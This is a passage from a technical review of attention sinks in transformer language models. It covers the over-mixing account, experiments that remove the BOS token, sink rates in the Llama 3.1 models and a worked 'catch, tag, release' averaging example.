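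Experiments support the idea that it matters that the whole text can attend to the sink token. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models trained with a fixed mask token at a chosen position. When the mask token was at position 2, it replaced the first token as the sink. When it was at about position 16 or later, the first token was the sink again. A token that is always the same thus seems to make a better sink than an ordinary first word, but only if nearly all the other tokens can attend to it.

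Sliding-window attention, in which each token attends to only a limited number of recent tokens, removes the first token's advantage. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report that in models combining sliding-window and ordinary attention layers, only the ordinary layers have a first-token sink. They also removed BOS from several models at test time. The sink rate fell only from 94% to 89% in Llama 3.1 8B, but from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B-v0.3. They attribute the difference to sliding-window training, which would have kept Mistral from learning to find the first position without BOS, but they did not train a model to check this. Mistral's loss didn't rise when the sink vanished (it went from 2.44 to 2.39), but the texts were at most 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for over-mixing.

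The bound alone doesn't favour attending to the first token over each token attending to itself. If each token attended only to itself, all the off-diagonal weights would be zero, and so would the path sum between any two tokens. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, find this pattern in some heads. At least 40% of the attention is on the diagonal in 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B, but in only 0.6% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

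One explanation for the preference for sinks is that they need smaller weights, and training usually penalises large weights. In the simplest case, every token has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. A head can then make $n$ tokens attend to one sink using a query-key matrix that responds along a single direction, with a penalty proportional to $\sqrt n$. To make every token attend to itself, the matrix must distinguish all $n$ tokens, and the penalty is proportional to $n$. With 1,000 tokens, the penalty for the sink is about 32 times smaller.

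Súkeník and colleagues also trained single blocks on a copying task. For texts longer than 100 tokens, the total size of the weights in the self-attending solution grew almost in proportion to length (exponent 0.94), while in the sink solution it barely grew (0.09). Their theory doesn't yet fully cover the rotary position encodings that most current models use, but it fills a gap in the over-mixing account by giving a reason to stop the mixing by using a sink rather than some other method.

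*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the sink's position that does not involve over-mixing. It suggests that training selects the first token as the sink because that token is not averaged with others and so stands out even before training. This is only a hypothesis, but it means that the sink's position alone is not evidence that the sink is a defence against mixing.

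### What the bound leaves out

The theorem gives an upper bound on sensitivity, so lowering the bound doesn't guarantee lower sensitivity. The bound ignores the fact that contributions from different heads and paths may cancel, and it is extremely loose. With 32 heads and 32 layers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the path weights reaching one token add up to $33^{32}$, or about $10^{49}$, before the factor $C^L$. If every head gave 0.8 of its attention to the first token, the part coming from later tokens would still be $7.4^{32}$, or about $10^{28}$. The bound therefore helps show which quantities matter, but it can't be used to calculate how much a real model mixes.

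The proof also leaves out the derivative through the softmax. In reality, changing a token changes its key and so the attention that it receives. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out the same gap in the 2024 analysis. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and make it to keep the result readable. For one head and two different tokens, the missing term is

$$\alpha_{ji}\,(v_i - o_j)\left(\frac{\partial s_{ji}}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}\right)^{\!\top},$$

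where $o_j$ is the head's output at token $j$ and $s_{ji}$ is its score for token $i$. This term has the same factor $\alpha_{ji}$ as the part that the proof keeps, so a sink that takes attention away from token $i$ tends to shrink both. For very small changes, then, the omission probably doesn't overturn the argument.

However, the bound covers only very small changes, and replacing one word with another is a larger change. In the earlier example of the apostrophe head, which uses invented scores, an ordinary token gets about 0.006 of the attention, but an apostrophe in the right place gets 0.99. A sink head can therefore be insensitive to small disturbances and still respond strongly when a token is replaced by one the head detects, which is presumably what a useful head should do.

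The total path weight is the same with or without a sink. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the formula. Each attention row sums to 1, so with one head every row of $\bar\alpha$ sums to 2, and over two layers the paths to token 4 always add up to 4.

| Path weight to token 4 from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 1.021 | 0.771 | 0.646 | 1.563 |
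| With a sink | 2.560 | 0.158 | 0.144 | 1.138 |

The sink moves weight from the other tokens to token 1. Token 4's own input now outweighs tokens 2 and 3 together by nearly four to one, whereas they were about equal under even attention. This is the benefit described in the over-mixing account. But token 1 now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. If its content varied from text to text and reached the other tokens at full strength, it would dominate them, and the sink would have replaced one form of mixing with another. The residual connection is also essential, because without it the last token would keep only 4% of its path weight on tokens 2 to 4, compared with 48% under even attention.

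The shift is harmless only if the first token's content is constant or its value vector is small. The bound includes neither condition. It can't account for a small value vector because it measures how the output changes when the first token changes, and a value vector can be near zero and still be sensitive to changes in the token. Barbero and colleagues discuss the small value vector of BOS separately from the theorem.

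Trained models seem to meet both conditions fairly well. If the text starts with BOS, the content is constant by construction. If it doesn't, the spike still gives the first token nearly the same direction in every text, as Peng and colleagues confirmed for 1,024 texts in Llama 3.1 8B without BOS. They also give a formula that shows why such a vector is hard to disturb. A small change $\delta$ to a residual vector $x$ alters its normalised version by about

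$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\delta_\perp ,$$

where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $x$. They use the formula to explain why the direction stays stable during training, but it applies equally to disturbances of the input. In Llama-2-7B, with a largest value of about 2,600 and $d=4096$, the factor $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$ is at least 41 for the first token, while for ordinary tokens it is probably below 1. Normalisation would then damp a disturbance at the first token at least forty times as much. The spike may thus be part of what makes the sink safe, in addition to giving it a recognisable key.

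*Attention Sink in Transformers* describes how sink tokens add nearly the same vector to every token's attention output, which acts as a constant bias. This bias carries no information about the text, but a large one pushes all the tokens in a common direction and so makes them more alike. A small value vector at the sink token also avoids this problem.

**Path sums and measured influence.** Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, compared several kinds of path sum with the influence of input tokens in trained models. They replace each layer by

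$$R^{(\ell)} = (1-\lambda_\ell)\,I + \lambda_\ell A^{(\ell)},$$

where $\lambda_\ell$ is the strength of attention relative to the residual connection. With $\lambda_\ell = \tfrac12$ throughout, this is the one-head path sum of the bound divided by $2^L$. That version missed the measured pattern of influence about as badly as one without residual connections. When they estimated $\lambda_\ell$ for each layer from the model's forward pass, the average discrepancy fell by about 85% across 30 combinations of models and datasets.

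The attention weights alone are therefore a poor guide to influence, which also depends heavily on the size of attention's updates. Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove, under assumptions that keep the weights bounded, that influence collapses onto the first token in an infinitely deep model exactly when the $\lambda_\ell$ add up to infinity. A layer full of approximate no-ops would presumably have a small $\lambda_\ell$. If so, sinks protect the model mainly by shrinking attention's updates and only secondarily by redirecting the paths.

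The over-mixing account also requires that denser attention make tokens more alike, because tokens can have low sensitivity to one another and still have similar representations. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, in a single attention step, denser attention can make tokens either more or less alike. For example, if a head subtracts from each token part of what makes it distinctive, attending to itself brings a token closer to the others, and spreading the attention preserves more of the difference.

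In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B, about half of the heads met the condition under which denser attention raises similarity between tokens, and few met the condition under which it lowers similarity. Replacing the real attention weights with uniform ones markedly raised the average cosine similarity. Denser attention therefore usually makes tokens more similar in trained models, though the architecture doesn't force this.

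### The two predictions

Barbero and colleagues predict from their analysis that sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, because both kinds of model have more mixing to control.

The bound gives little support for the prediction about longer texts. Under even attention, the influence of any single token shrinks as the text grows. In the two-layer example, the path sum from token 2 to the last token is 0.771 for 4 tokens, 0.062 for 100 and 0.0085 for 1,000. These values agree with an exact formula for even attention in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026). The combined weight of all the tokens other than the last rises only from 2.44 for 4 tokens to 2.98 for 100, and it can never exceed 3.

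The support has to come from two other results on long texts: dispersion, which Barbero and colleagues cite at this point, and representational collapse. Both are reasons why less mixing would help a model trained on long texts. But dispersion also weakens sinks, so the sink would get stronger only if training increased its score lead by more than enough to offset the extra tokens. This is plausible, but the theory doesn't show that it happens.

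The prediction about larger models follows more closely from the bound, at least for depth and the number of heads, because depth is an exponent in the bound and each head adds its own weights to every path. The paper doesn't give a figure, but the formula allows a rough estimate. With one head per layer and a sink share of 0.8, the path weights from all tokens after the first add up to at most $1.2^{32}$, or about 342, over 32 layers. Keeping that limit the same over 126 layers, the depth of Llama 3.1 405B, would require a share of about 0.95.

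Counting heads makes the requirement much stricter. If a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer had a sink share of 0.8, one with 126 layers and 128 heads per layer would need about 0.995 to keep the same sum. The real 405B model gives the first token almost 80% of its attention on a typical prompt, so sinks can't be the only thing limiting mixing there. Smaller weights could also limit it, because the constant $C$ and the heads' matrices need not stay the same size as models grow. The width of the residual stream, which also increases in larger models, doesn't appear in the path sum.

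The no-op account could make the same prediction about size without assuming over-mixing. If larger models have more specialised heads, each head will be irrelevant to more of the text, so more heads will put their attention where it has little effect on the output.

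## Tests of the over-mixing account

Barbero and colleagues tested their account in four experiments. Three count sinks in models that differ in training or size. Only the fourth measures mixing directly, by following a small change in the input through Gemma 7B. It has a serious confound, because it involves removing the BOS token, which can damage a model in other ways.

### Longer training texts

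The prediction about context length is hard to check in released models because outsiders know little about how companies trained them. Barbero and colleagues trained their own Llama-2-style models of about 120 million parameters and varied the length of the training texts. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens, with the same number of tokens in every training step.

The model trained on 128-token texts ended up with almost no sink on the first token. The sink rate rose with text length and then levelled off. None of the models had sinks at the start of training, and those trained on longer texts generally developed them faster. All of the models reached similar validation losses.

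The over-mixing account predicts this trend, and the equal token budget rules out the simplest objection, that the long-text models had more training. But the sink rates come from the first 64 tokens of 170 test texts. Over-mixing should cause little trouble at that length, and measuring on such short text may also exaggerate the trend.

To see why, suppose that a head's score for the first token exceeds its score for every other token by a fixed margin $g$, and write $r = e^g$. Token $i$ then gives the first token a share $r/(r+i-1)$ of its attention, and the head's average over the test text is

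$$\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}\frac{r}{r+i-1}.$$

A head that gives the first token 5% of its attention at the end of a 128-token text has $r \approx 6.7$ and an average of 0.25, which is below the usual threshold of 0.3. A head that gives the first token 5% at the end of a 2,048-token text has $r \approx 108$ and an average of 0.79. Both heads give the first token the same share of attention at the end of their full-length training texts, but only the long-text head counts as a sink head. Part of the trend could therefore come from heads that have merely learned to keep a small share of attention on the first token among more tokens.

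The trend also has an explanation that doesn't involve mixing. A spike hides nearly all of a token's own content from later blocks, so when an ordinary first word becomes a sink, the model loses the content of one token per text. That is one token in 128 for the shortest texts, but only one in 2,048 for texts of 2,048 tokens. If sinks are useful simply as a place for idle heads to put their attention, training should produce them more readily when texts are long. A fixed BOS token has no content to lose, so repeating the experiment with one at the start of each text would help to distinguish the explanations.

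A model without sinks did about as well on short texts as models with sinks did on long ones. Barbero and colleagues take the similar losses as a further sign that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long texts. The losses don't show that sinks are necessary, because the experiment didn't include a model trained on long texts with sinks prevented.

### Larger models in the Llama 3.1 family

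To test the prediction about size, Barbero and colleagues compared three released models from one family, assuming that Meta trained them in much the same way. They used a strict threshold of 0.8. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Sink rate | Heads per layer below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | 17.3 |
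| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 73.49% | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | 78.29% | 27.8 |

The 405B model's sink rate of 78.29% is the share of heads that give BOS more than 0.8 of their attention on average. The paper also reports that almost 80% of all attention goes to BOS on a typical prompt. The two figures are easy to confuse, but their similarity is a coincidence. With the same sink rate, the share of attention going to BOS could be anywhere from 63%, if the sink heads only just pass the threshold and the others ignore BOS, to 96%, if the sink heads attend only to BOS and the others fall just short of 0.8.

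The comparison uses a stricter threshold than the usual 0.3. At 0.3, Llama 3 8B already scores 99%, so a larger model could hardly score higher. The table is therefore better evidence that sinks get stronger with size than that they get more common.

These rates also come from the first 64 tokens of 170 prompts, which range from medical abstracts to chat logs. This makes the comparison between models fair, but doesn't show how they differ on long texts.

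The main difficulty is that there are only three models, and they differ in several ways at once. The 405B model has more layers than the 8B model, more heads in each layer and a wider residual stream, and Meta may have trained it differently. We therefore can't separate the effect of depth, which is central to the over-mixing account, from that of the number of heads. Head dimension is 128 in all three models, which matters because Sun and colleagues found stronger sinks in models with larger heads.

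The number of heads per layer without a strong sink also fits the over-mixing account poorly. It is about 17 in both the 8B and the 70B model, although the larger model has two and a half times as many layers in which mixing can build up. In the 405B model it is 28. If sinks kept total mixing under control, one might expect a deeper model to have fewer active heads in each layer. Perhaps each head contributes a smaller part of the update when a layer has more heads, in which case the share of active heads matters more than the number. But the figures fit the no-op account at least as well. On that account, a model may need a certain number of heads for any given text, and the rest may be idle because they specialise in something else.

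Barbero and colleagues also found that the middle layers are much more active than the others. Their bound doesn't predict this, since it weights attention equally in every layer.

### One changed word in Gemma 7B

To test mixing itself, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare, keeping the number of tokens the same. They ran both versions through Gemma 7B and compared the tokens' representations throughout the model. Then they repeated the comparison without the BOS token.

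The changed word affected the representations much more when BOS was absent. The attention maps of four example heads also became much smoother without it. (In another test, on long sums, Gemma's token representations were less spread out without BOS.)

This test estimates the sensitivity in the theorem, but it changes a whole word, while the theorem concerns very small changes. The result fits the prediction well but comes from one pair of prompts and one model.

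The softmax also nearly guarantees a larger effect when BOS is removed, because the remaining tokens take over the attention that BOS held, as in Xiao and colleagues' streaming experiment. Gemma's heads learned their value and output matrices while BOS was absorbing much of the attention, so those matrices may be far too large for the attention weights that result without it. A model trained without a sink could have learned smaller matrices and might mix no more than Gemma does with BOS. The experiment therefore shows that the trained model relies on its sink to limit mixing, but it can't show that training produced the sink for that reason.

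### What removing BOS does to a trained model

In their last experiment, Barbero and colleagues tested whether BOS itself matters or any first token works as well. The answer depends on how developers prepare the training data. They also found that removing BOS can do much more than increase mixing.

Developers usually join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, a process called packing. A sequence can then start in the middle of one document and contain several others. Ordinary causal masking lets tokens attend to earlier documents in the same sequence, even unrelated ones. Intra-document masking prevents this.

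Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models under several of these arrangements, using 30 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. They tested the models on 100 validation sequences of between 512 and 2,048 tokens.

| Masking in training | BOS in training | BOS at test time | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | None | No | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Causal | None | Yes | 65.10% | 2.69 |
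| Causal | Always first in the sequence | Yes | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Causal | Always first in the sequence | No | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Intra-document | None | No | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Before each document | Yes | 83.33% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Before each document | No | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Intra-document | Always first in the sequence | Yes | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Always first in the sequence | No | 0.00% | 7.78 |

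(The models without BOS in training still had a token that marked the end of each document. In the second row, that token takes the place of BOS.)

The causal rows include the two models described earlier, one of which can form a sink only on BOS. Without BOS, that model's perplexity rises from about 15 to about 1,900, so it hardly works as a language model.

This matters for the Gemma result because Barbero and colleagues, as they acknowledge, can't account for how others trained the released models. If Gemma was always trained with BOS first, removing it may have damaged the model in the same way as the one with a loss of 7.56. Almost any change to the input might then spread further than usual, and the extra mixing could be a result of the damage rather than its cause. Gemma's loss on the Shakespeare paragraph with and without BOS would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't report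 it.

Other models would make better subjects for the same test. In the model trained with BOS before each document, removing BOS lowers the sink rate from 83% to 50% but raises the loss by only 0.01. Among released models, Mistral-7B-v0.3 looks suitable, since Peng and colleagues found that it lost its sinks without BOS but did no worse on short texts. Llama 3.1 8B, which kept nearly all of its sinks, could serve as a control. If removing BOS made the effect of a changed word spread further in Mistral but not in Llama, the missing sink would be a much better explanation than the missing token.

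The sink rates raise another problem for the over-mixing account. The three intra-document models have the same size, sequence length and, in their usual condition, loss (2.67), but their sink rates are 28%, 83% and 91%. If a model's sink rate reflected its need to limit mixing, these rates should have been similar. Intra-document masking leaves less text to mix, which may be why the rate without BOS is lower than the 65% under causal masking. But adding BOS before each document raises the rate from 28% to 83% without giving any token more text to attend to. The model with the lowest rate may have other sinks that the measure misses, since it counts only the first position. Even so, the availability of a convenient token seems to matter at least as much as the pressure to limit mixing.

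*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports a related test on five released models. The test removed BOS and forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in every layer. The sink measure at that position rose in all five models, as it did when the test was repeated at positions 8 and 32. At positions 8 and 32, the measure reached between 0.47 and 0.85 in four of the models. In Mistral-7B-v0.3 it rose only from 0.07 to 0.13 at position 8 and from 0 to 0.09 at position 32, which fits that model's dependence on BOS.

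The 31 tokens before position 32 can't attend to a sink there, so that sink is poorly placed to limit mixing. It still forms, like the sink that Li and colleagues created by keeping a token from blending with others. This is consistent with Barbero and colleagues' view that BOS itself isn't essential. It also means that finding a sink on whatever token comes first is weak evidence about the sink's purpose, since the same circuit would put it there under any of the accounts.

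### Later measurements of mixing

Counting sinks can't replace measuring mixing, as Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, makes precise with a quantity called the Dobrushin coefficient. For an attention matrix $A$ it is

$$\kappa(A) = \tfrac12 \max_{u,t}\sum_j |A_{uj}-A_{tj}| ,$$

half the largest total difference between two tokens' attention weights. After one step of attention, the largest distance between two tokens is at most $\kappa(A)$ times what it was before. If each token attends only to itself, $\kappa$ is 1 and the tokens can stay as far apart as they were. If every token attends evenly to all of them, $\kappa$ is 0 and the outputs are identical. Yet each token receives the same total attention in both cases, so no measure of received attention can tell them apart. A perfect sink also has a $\kappa$ of 0, because every token receives the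 same value vector. (All of this is before the residual connection adds the old vectors back.)

No published experiment seems yet to have changed only the sink in a language model and then measured how much its tokens mix, though several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), which Barbero and Arroyo also co-wrote, tracks a "mixing score" through the layers of several language models. The score drops abruptly from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers, at about the depth where sinks appear. But the score is low whenever each token concentrates its attention on any single target. A layer full of sinks gets a low score almost by definition, so the drop isn't independent evidence that the tokens' contents mix less.

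Súkeník and colleagues measured the similarity of the tokens themselves and found that it rose when they replaced real attention weights with even ones, though less in GPT2-XL than in the other models. They also tested the parts of an attention step separately in Llama 3 8B. When they applied a head's value and output matrices to each token separately and added the result to the residual stream, the tokens became less alike. Applying the head's real attention weights as well made the tokens more alike again, and this second effect was slightly stronger on average. The increase in similarity was larger in heads with nearly even attention.

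These measurements cover only one step at a time, and they don't isolate the sink, because giving a head even weights changes everything about it, including its useful patterns. When Súkeník and colleagues compared individual heads with their theory, they left out sink patterns because the theory interpolates between self-attention and even attention. They also point out that moving attention from an even pattern to a sink with a zero value only scales the head's output down. On that view, a smaller output matrix could keep tokens apart just as well as a sink, although it would shrink the head's output on every text and not just where the head is idle.

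Experiments that edit only the sink are easier to find in other kinds of transformers. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments in vision transformers, which process patches of an image and have no causal mask. The researchers selected sinks with very small value vectors and either changed the value vector or removed the attention to the sink. Setting the value vector to zero had little effect on the final patch representations, but giving the sink an ordinary value vector or removing the attention to it was disruptive.

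Removing BOS eliminates the token's own contribution and also shifts the attention it received to other tokens. These edits separate the two effects. For this type of sink, the contribution hardly matters, but having a place to put attention does. That fits both the no-op and the over-mixing accounts. It would favour over-mixing only if the disruption consisted of patches becoming more alike, and Fesser and colleagues measured how much the representations changed, not in which direction.

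*One Token Is Enough* (2026) took the opposite approach and added a sink. Diffusion language models produce text by gradually filling in masked tokens, and their sink changes position as they do so. Giving them a dedicated sink token at a stable position consistently improved their performance. A stable sink evidently helps these models, but the evidence consists of performance, attention patterns and vector lengths, so the benefit could come from an easier no-op.

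The closest match to the missing experiment is in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studied $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot-control model that plans 50 actions at once from images and an instruction. Each action has its own token, which can attend to the other actions and to the BOS token at the start of the input. Like a typical sink, BOS receives a lot of attention and has a small value vector. Masking it returns its attention to the other tokens, so under the over-mixing account the action tokens should become more similar. Their spread barely changed, at 0.987 of its normal value.

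Setting the value vector of BOS to zero, without changing the attention weights, increased the spread to 1.381 times normal. In two runs, it also raised the robot's success rate, by 13.2 and 6.0 percentage points. In this model, the vector that BOS adds to every action token seems to draw the tokens together, while the attention BOS absorbs seems to do little to keep them apart. Testing the over-mixing account requires measurements of this kind, and this one doesn't support it. However, the result comes from only one trained model on five simulated kitchen tasks. It may not carry over to language models, because this model has 18 layers, compared with 32 in the smallest Llama 3.1 model, and its action tokens attend in both directions.

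Bismuth tested the account on models that have little mixing to control. He trained transformers on molecules, with each atom as a token, starting from GRIT, an architecture that compares tokens without a dot product. In the layer where sinks were most common, an average of 9% of its heads shared a sink. Replacing GRIT's scoring formula with the usual dot product, with the other components unchanged, raised this to 68%.

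The replacement also made the model much less accurate, so Bismuth compared a second pair of models, which were equally accurate and had no information about the molecules' structure. The sink rate was 21% with GRIT's formula and 53% with the dot product, so the difference in accuracy doesn't explain the difference in sinks.

In every version of the model, the tokens were further from their common average, relative to their size, in the last layer than in the first. These ten-layer models therefore had hardly any over-mixing to prevent, but the dot-product versions still readily formed sinks. Removing all attention to the most-attended atom increased their error by at most about a fifth more than removing attention to a random one. Softmax attention with dot products can thus produce sinks without a need to prevent over-mixing, at least on small molecules. Sinks might still help limit mixing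 in a model with 126 layers and thousands of tokens, and Bismuth leaves open whether they protect deeper graph transformers.

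## How a sink can tag the tokens that attend to it

The no-op and over-mixing accounts both work best when a sink contributes nothing. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks*, propose a role for sinks that depends on what they contribute. They are especially interested in sinks beyond the first token, such as punctuation marks, which turn up in different places in different prompts. They call the mechanism "catch, tag, release":

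1. The sink catches a run of tokens, meaning that in some head the tokens after it give it most of their attention.
2. The head tags those tokens. Each of them takes most of its update from the sink's value vector, so they all receive nearly the same update.
3. The head releases the tokens into the residual stream, where the tag is added to each token's own content. A later layer can then retrieve the tagged tokens as a group.

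In symbols, suppose that token $i$ gives the sink at position $t$ a share $\alpha_{it}$ of its attention, and let $r_i$ be the average value vector of the other tokens it attends to. The head's output is

$$o_i = \alpha_{it}\,v_t + (1-\alpha_{it})\,r_i .$$

With $\alpha_{it} = 0.95$ and $v_t = (2, 1)$, a token with $r_i = (0.6, 0.6)$ gets the update (1.93, 0.98), and one with $r_i = (-1, 0.4)$ gets (1.85, 0.97). The two values of $r_i$ differ a lot, but the updates are nearly the same. Let $u$ be this shared update after the output matrix maps it into the residual stream. A later head with query $q$ and key matrix $W_K$ then scores every tagged token higher by about $q\cdot W_K u$, ignoring normalisation.

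Because of the causal mask, tokens before a sink can't attend to it or receive its tag, so a tag from a full stop marks text that comes after the full stop. A tag from the first token is less useful for marking position, because the whole text comes after that token. The tag can still distinguish tokens if some attend to the sink and others don't, as in the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B.

### A sink that writes

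If $v_t$ is close to zero, so is the tag. The first token in Llama 3 8B has very short value vectors, so it is poorly suited to tagging, however much attention it gets. The same token can still write a tag in another head where its value vector is longer, since each head has its own value matrix.

Fesser and colleagues produced both silent and writing sinks in small controlled tasks. In one task, the model had to shrink its update for tokens with a flag. The sink grew more pronounced as the required update approached zero, though sinks also formed for nonzero targets. In the other task, a source token had to broadcast to the rest, and the model had to identify the source by its content. That sink's value vectors stayed about as large as those of ordinary content. Both layers could have shared the broadcasting, but in the solution Fesser and colleagues analysed, the first layer did it, and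 in the second layer each token mostly attended to itself.

There is also a hint that some sinks in large models write to the tokens that attend to them. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that relies most on sinks with large value vectors, even though its inputs come only from attention maps.

### The averaging task

Zhang and colleagues devised a minimal problem to show what a tag could be good for. The input is a sequence of $T$ tokens, all of them numbers except for a separator at position $t$. At the last token, the model must output the average of the numbers after the separator:

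$$\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{T} x_i .$$

The last token should attend evenly to the numbers after the separator and ignore those before it. One layer of attention has trouble doing this, because an attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares, and a 0.5 before the separator has the same embedding as a 0.5 after it. Relative positions wouldn't help much, because the separator can be anywhere.

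Their model has two layers with one head each. It has no feed-forward blocks, normalisation or positional encoding. Every token has two channels, one for its number and one for the tag:

$$e_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ for a number}, \qquad e_t = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -s \end{pmatrix} \text{ for the separator}.$$

The constant $s$ is the tag strength. Let $W_{QK}$ be the matrix that combines a head's queries and keys, so that token $i$'s score for token $j$ is $e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$. The construction works with these weights:

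$$W_{QK}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & b \\ 0 & d \end{pmatrix}, \quad d > 0 .$$

In the first layer, a number's score for another number is $x_i x_j + 1$, and its score for the separator is $s$, so the separator becomes a sink for later tokens when $s$ is large. The separator's value vector is $(0, s)$, and a number's is $(0, 1)$. The residual connection adds the head's output to the token's old vector. That output is zero in the first channel, so every number stays there unchanged.

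Write $\tau_j$ for the second channel of token $j$ after this layer. The last token's score for token $j$ in the second layer is then

$$(b\,x_T + d\,\tau_T)\,\tau_j ,$$

so tokens with a large tag attract attention and the numbers themselves hardly matter. The second layer uses these weights to average the first channel, and that average is the model's answer. (It has no residual connection at this point, which would add the last number to the result.)

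### A worked example

Take the sequence 0.2, 0.5, separator, 0.4, 0.8, with $s = 10$, $b = 0$ and $d = 1$. The correct answer is 0.6.

In the first layer, the last token's scores for the five tokens are 1.16, 1.40, 10, 1.32 and 1.64. Its attention to the separator is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + e^{1.16} + e^{1.40} + e^{1.32} + e^{1.64}} = \frac{22026.5}{22026.5 + 16.1} \approx 0.9993 .$$

The head's output in the tag channel is therefore $0.9993\times 10 + 0.0007\times 1 \approx 9.993$. Adding the old value of −1 leaves a tag of 8.993. The same calculation for every token gives this table.

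| Token | Embedding | Attention to separator | Head output | After the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.2, −1) | none | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, −1) | none | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| Separator | (0, −10) | 1.0000 | (0, 10) | (0, 0.000) |
| 0.4 | (0.4, −1) | 0.9996 | (0, 9.996) | (0.4, 8.996) |
| 0.8 | (0.8, −1) | 0.9993 | (0, 9.993) | (0.8, 8.993) |

The two numbers before the separator can attend only to numbers, each of which has a value of 1 in the tag channel. This value exactly cancels their starting value of −1. The separator attends almost entirely to itself, and its value of 10 cancels its starting value of −10.

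In the second layer, the last token multiplies its own tag by each of the others. The first three tokens score about 0, the fourth scores $8.993\times 8.996 \approx 80.91$, and the last scores $8.993^2 \approx 80.88$. Compared with scores near 81, a score of 0 gets essentially no weight. The difference of about 0.025 between the last two gives them weights of 0.5061 and 0.4939, so the output is

$$0.5061\times 0.4 + 0.4939\times 0.8 \approx 0.598 .$$

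The small error arises because the last token divides its attention among more tokens than the one before it, so its tag is slightly weaker. Repeating the calculation with other values of $s$ shows that a stronger tag reduces the error.

| Tag strength $s$ | Last token's attention to separator | Tags of 0.4 and 0.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.554 | 1.36 and 1.11 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.902 | 3.76 and 3.61 | 0.546 |
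| 7 | 0.985 | 5.95 and 5.91 | 0.579 |
| 10 | 0.9993 | 9.00 and 8.99 | 0.598 |
| 20 | 1.0000 | 19.00 and 19.00 | 0.600 |

At $s = 3$, the second layer still puts 27% of its attention on the separator and the numbers before it, and the output is close to 0.475, the average of all four numbers. From $s = 5$ on, it puts almost no attention there, and the remaining error comes from the unequal tags.

### Why the output converges

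Zhang and colleagues prove that the output approaches the correct average for a given sequence as $s$ goes to infinity. They compare the last token's score for itself with its score for each other token, and the proof has three cases. It is easiest to follow with the tags written out. With the weights above and $A_{jt}$ for token $j$'s first-layer attention to the separator,

$$\tau_j = \begin{cases} 0 & j < t,\\ -(s-1)(1-A_{tt}) & j = t,\\ (s-1)\,A_{jt} & j > t. \end{cases}$$

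The last token's score for a number before the separator is lower than its score for itself by about $d\,s^2$. The term with $b$ grows only like $s$, so the value of $b$ doesn't matter in the limit. As $s$ grows, the gap goes to infinity and the number's attention weight goes to zero.

The separator must also be excluded from the second layer's average, because its number channel holds a 0. Including it in the example would make the average 0.4. In the first layer, the separator's score for itself is $s^2$ and its score for any number is $s$, so as $s$ grows, $A_{tt}$ approaches 1 extremely fast and the separator's tag vanishes.

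Two tagged tokens are harder to handle because they need equal weights, and the factor $s^2$ that suppresses the untagged tokens also magnifies any difference between the tags. The proof works because $A_{jt}$ falls short of 1 by an amount proportional to $e^{-s}$, and $s^2e^{-s}$ goes to zero as $s$ grows. This product is about 0.0045 at $s = 10$ and less than one in a million at $s = 20$.

The theorem keeps the sequence fixed while the tag grows, so it doesn't guarantee that one tag strength will work for every length. Suppose that all the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and that 1,000 of them follow the separator in the example. With $s = 10$, the first token after the separator gives it 99.9% of its attention, but the last token gives it at most 89%. Their tags are then at least 0.98 apart, and the second layer gives the first token over 2,500 times as much weight as the last, so the output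 is nothing like an average. This is the dispersion problem again, but raising $s$ to 20 solves it here, because the weights of any two tagged numbers then differ by less than 1%.

The mechanism in this form also can't distinguish between segments that follow identical separators. If a sequence has two such separators, tokens after the second one split their attention between the two. Both separators have the same value vector, so these tokens get the same tag as the tokens between the separators. The model then averages everything after the first separator together. To divide a text into several segments, a model would need different tags, or heads that favour the nearest separator. This limit matters for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples, because the first version of the paper, from February 2025, proposes that tagging divides up the prompt.

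### The tag as an outlier feature

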